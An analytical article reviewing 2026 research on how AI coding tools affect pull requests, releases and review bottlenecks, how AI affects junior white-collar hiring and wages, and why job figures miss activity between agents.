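In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted into its software. The study *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

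The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company later reverted did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. By this comparison, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. Two other methods estimated that adopting AI raised output by only about 15%. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual level, but the researchers think these methods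 understate a gain that grows with use.

The company also didn't limit developers' spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. In older parts of the code, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

Nothing in these figures suggests that the company needed fewer developers. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them were probably managers who had written little code before. The researchers do not report how many people the company would have hired without AI.

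### Where the extra code went

Pull requests are only a middle stage in making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also covers the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

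| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. These results don't conflict with those of He and colleagues, who didn't measure output beyond pull requests. The main weakness is that developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may start using one just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

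They attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that has to follow. At that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that total output would rise by only 26% if half of a process became infinitely productive. But the estimate comes from fitting a bottleneck model to the shrinking gains, so it cannot show that bottlenecks caused them. An agent that wrote ten lines of code where one was enough would produce a similar pattern. Releases also vary in size, and a version with twice as many new features still counts as one.

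The company that He and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence of a bottleneck, because work piled up there. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. In MIT Sloan's account of the GitHub study, Demirer advises firms to look for stages where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

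The company had done much the same with code review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests had more than tripled, people still reviewed over twice as many as before. But they left written comments on 21% of all pull requests, down from 39%. The bottleneck created more work for people and gave the company a reason to automate that work within months.

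Delay probably explains some of the gap as well. The company needed ten months to approach its target for pull requests, and other departments may take longer to change how they test, sell and support software. But the newness of agents can't be the whole explanation, because in the GitHub data autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, also led to 36% more commits but only 10% more releases.

The strongest evidence of waste comes from what happens to apps after release. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The researchers cannot tell whether the apps are poor or people need more than three months to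 discover them. Their data also omit software that firms build for their own use, which could be valuable.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the study found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million there would be if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

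The study finds that most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, as in the example of the ten engineers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, that share hardly changed.

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. A rough calculation supports the hiring-boom explanation. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that core white-collar sectors added 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s. If the trend line rose at only half that rate, it would have gained about a million jobs since April 2023, while actual employment fell by 700,000. Employment would then have fallen by 1.7 million relative to the trend. Since the shortfall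 is now 1.5 million, employment would have started about 200,000 above the line.

However, we would expect firms that had hired too many people to shrink only as far as the trend, and employment is now well below it. Either something else has held hiring down, or the trend, which extends pre-pandemic growth by nearly seven years, is a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. If growth had slowed by about 220,000 jobs a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be no shortfall to explain.

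The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. According to Axios, employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. As late as March 2025, the best agents could complete hour-long software tasks only half the time, so they could hardly have been doing the work of hundreds of thousands of office staff in 2023. AI may still have reduced hiring before it could do the work, since Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests that some employers cut costs in anticipation of productivity gains.

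The same sectors kept producing more with fewer people, and Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, argues that these sectors have driven a surge in productivity across the economy. This pattern would fit AI replacing workers, but it could also reflect earlier overhiring, because a firm that lets go of people it never needed also produces more per employee.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. These findings fit the Burning Glass account well, but all the companies were Anthropic's customers, and a manager may find it easier to attribute a hiring freeze to AI than to admit to weak sales.

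Anthropic has also studied its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people's attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do.

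Junior posts have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, but a growing company can still hire more juniors as their share falls. If 40 of its 100 technical hires are junior one year and 50 of 200 are the next, the junior share drops from 40% to 25% even though it hired 10 more juniors. The smaller share suggests that as agents take on more of the work, the company prefers people who can already direct and judge that work.

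### Young workers, and everyone else's pay

If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, its first effects should fall on people who don't yet have a job, and those effects could easily go unnoticed in national totals. In the sample used for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), early-career workers held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. If their employment fell by a fifth and nobody else's changed, total employment in the sample would fall by only 1.5%.

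The lab also compared employment trends across occupations with how people in each occupation use AI. The trends were related to how much people used AI for automation, but not to how much they used it for augmentation. This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, because it suggests that the two kinds of use affect jobs differently, even though the labels fit individual sessions poorly. But it is only a correlation, and firms may be quickest to automate occupations that were already shrinking.

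The lab finds less evidence that AI is transforming the economy as a whole. It tracks 12 indicators of this, and as of May 2026 seven of them showed no evidence.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the asset manager Apollo found no detectable effect on employment. They used the Anthropic Economic Index to identify the occupations in which people use AI most, and compared changes in those occupations with changes elsewhere, across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Employment in the two groups did not diverge after 2023, but pay did. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations, and conclude that firms are gaining from AI by paying workers less rather than by employing fewer of them.

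Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large makes sense only if pay is several per cent lower than it would have been. If wage growth had only slowed from, say, 2% to 1.87%, the loss would be closer to $100 per worker.

Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, and the highest earners showed no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the missing office jobs. Pay in low-wage services can change for many reasons besides AI, and comparing occupations before and after 2023 does not remove their effects if they affected some occupations more than others. The study also averages over everyone in an occupation, including older workers, so it could miss a fall in the hiring of 23-year-olds. Its data end in 2025, before the most capable agents appeared.

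Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of junior office workers, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced employment as a whole. The jobs AI creates are harder to find in the data than the ones it prevents. An electrician who wires a data centre is counted among the 4.4 million added elsewhere in the economy, but the employment figures don't link her job to AI.

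### What job figures miss about agents

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI or firms that deploy it, and very little concerns agents that deal with one another. Suppose two companies each replace a purchasing clerk with an agent. Employment falls by two whether the agents bargain with each other over every order or fill in forms on each other's websites. Even an exact count of lost jobs would therefore not show whether an agent economy had formed.

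Payments between agents are far too small to explain the 1.5 million missing jobs. Even the highest estimate of genuine x402 payments on Base, $20.3 million over about nine months, comes to less than $14 per missing job. If AI has reduced white-collar hiring, it has almost certainly done so through tools and agents that work for a single employer.

The company that doubled its pull requests comes closest to the scenario. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of its pull requests and an AI system had reviewed 84%, so at least 74% had both an AI author and an AI reviewer. People reviewed only 68%, so at least 22% were written by AI and accepted without a human review, although the developers who submitted them may have read them first. A good deal of work therefore passed between AI systems without a separate human review, but the same company used both systems and neither paid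 the other.
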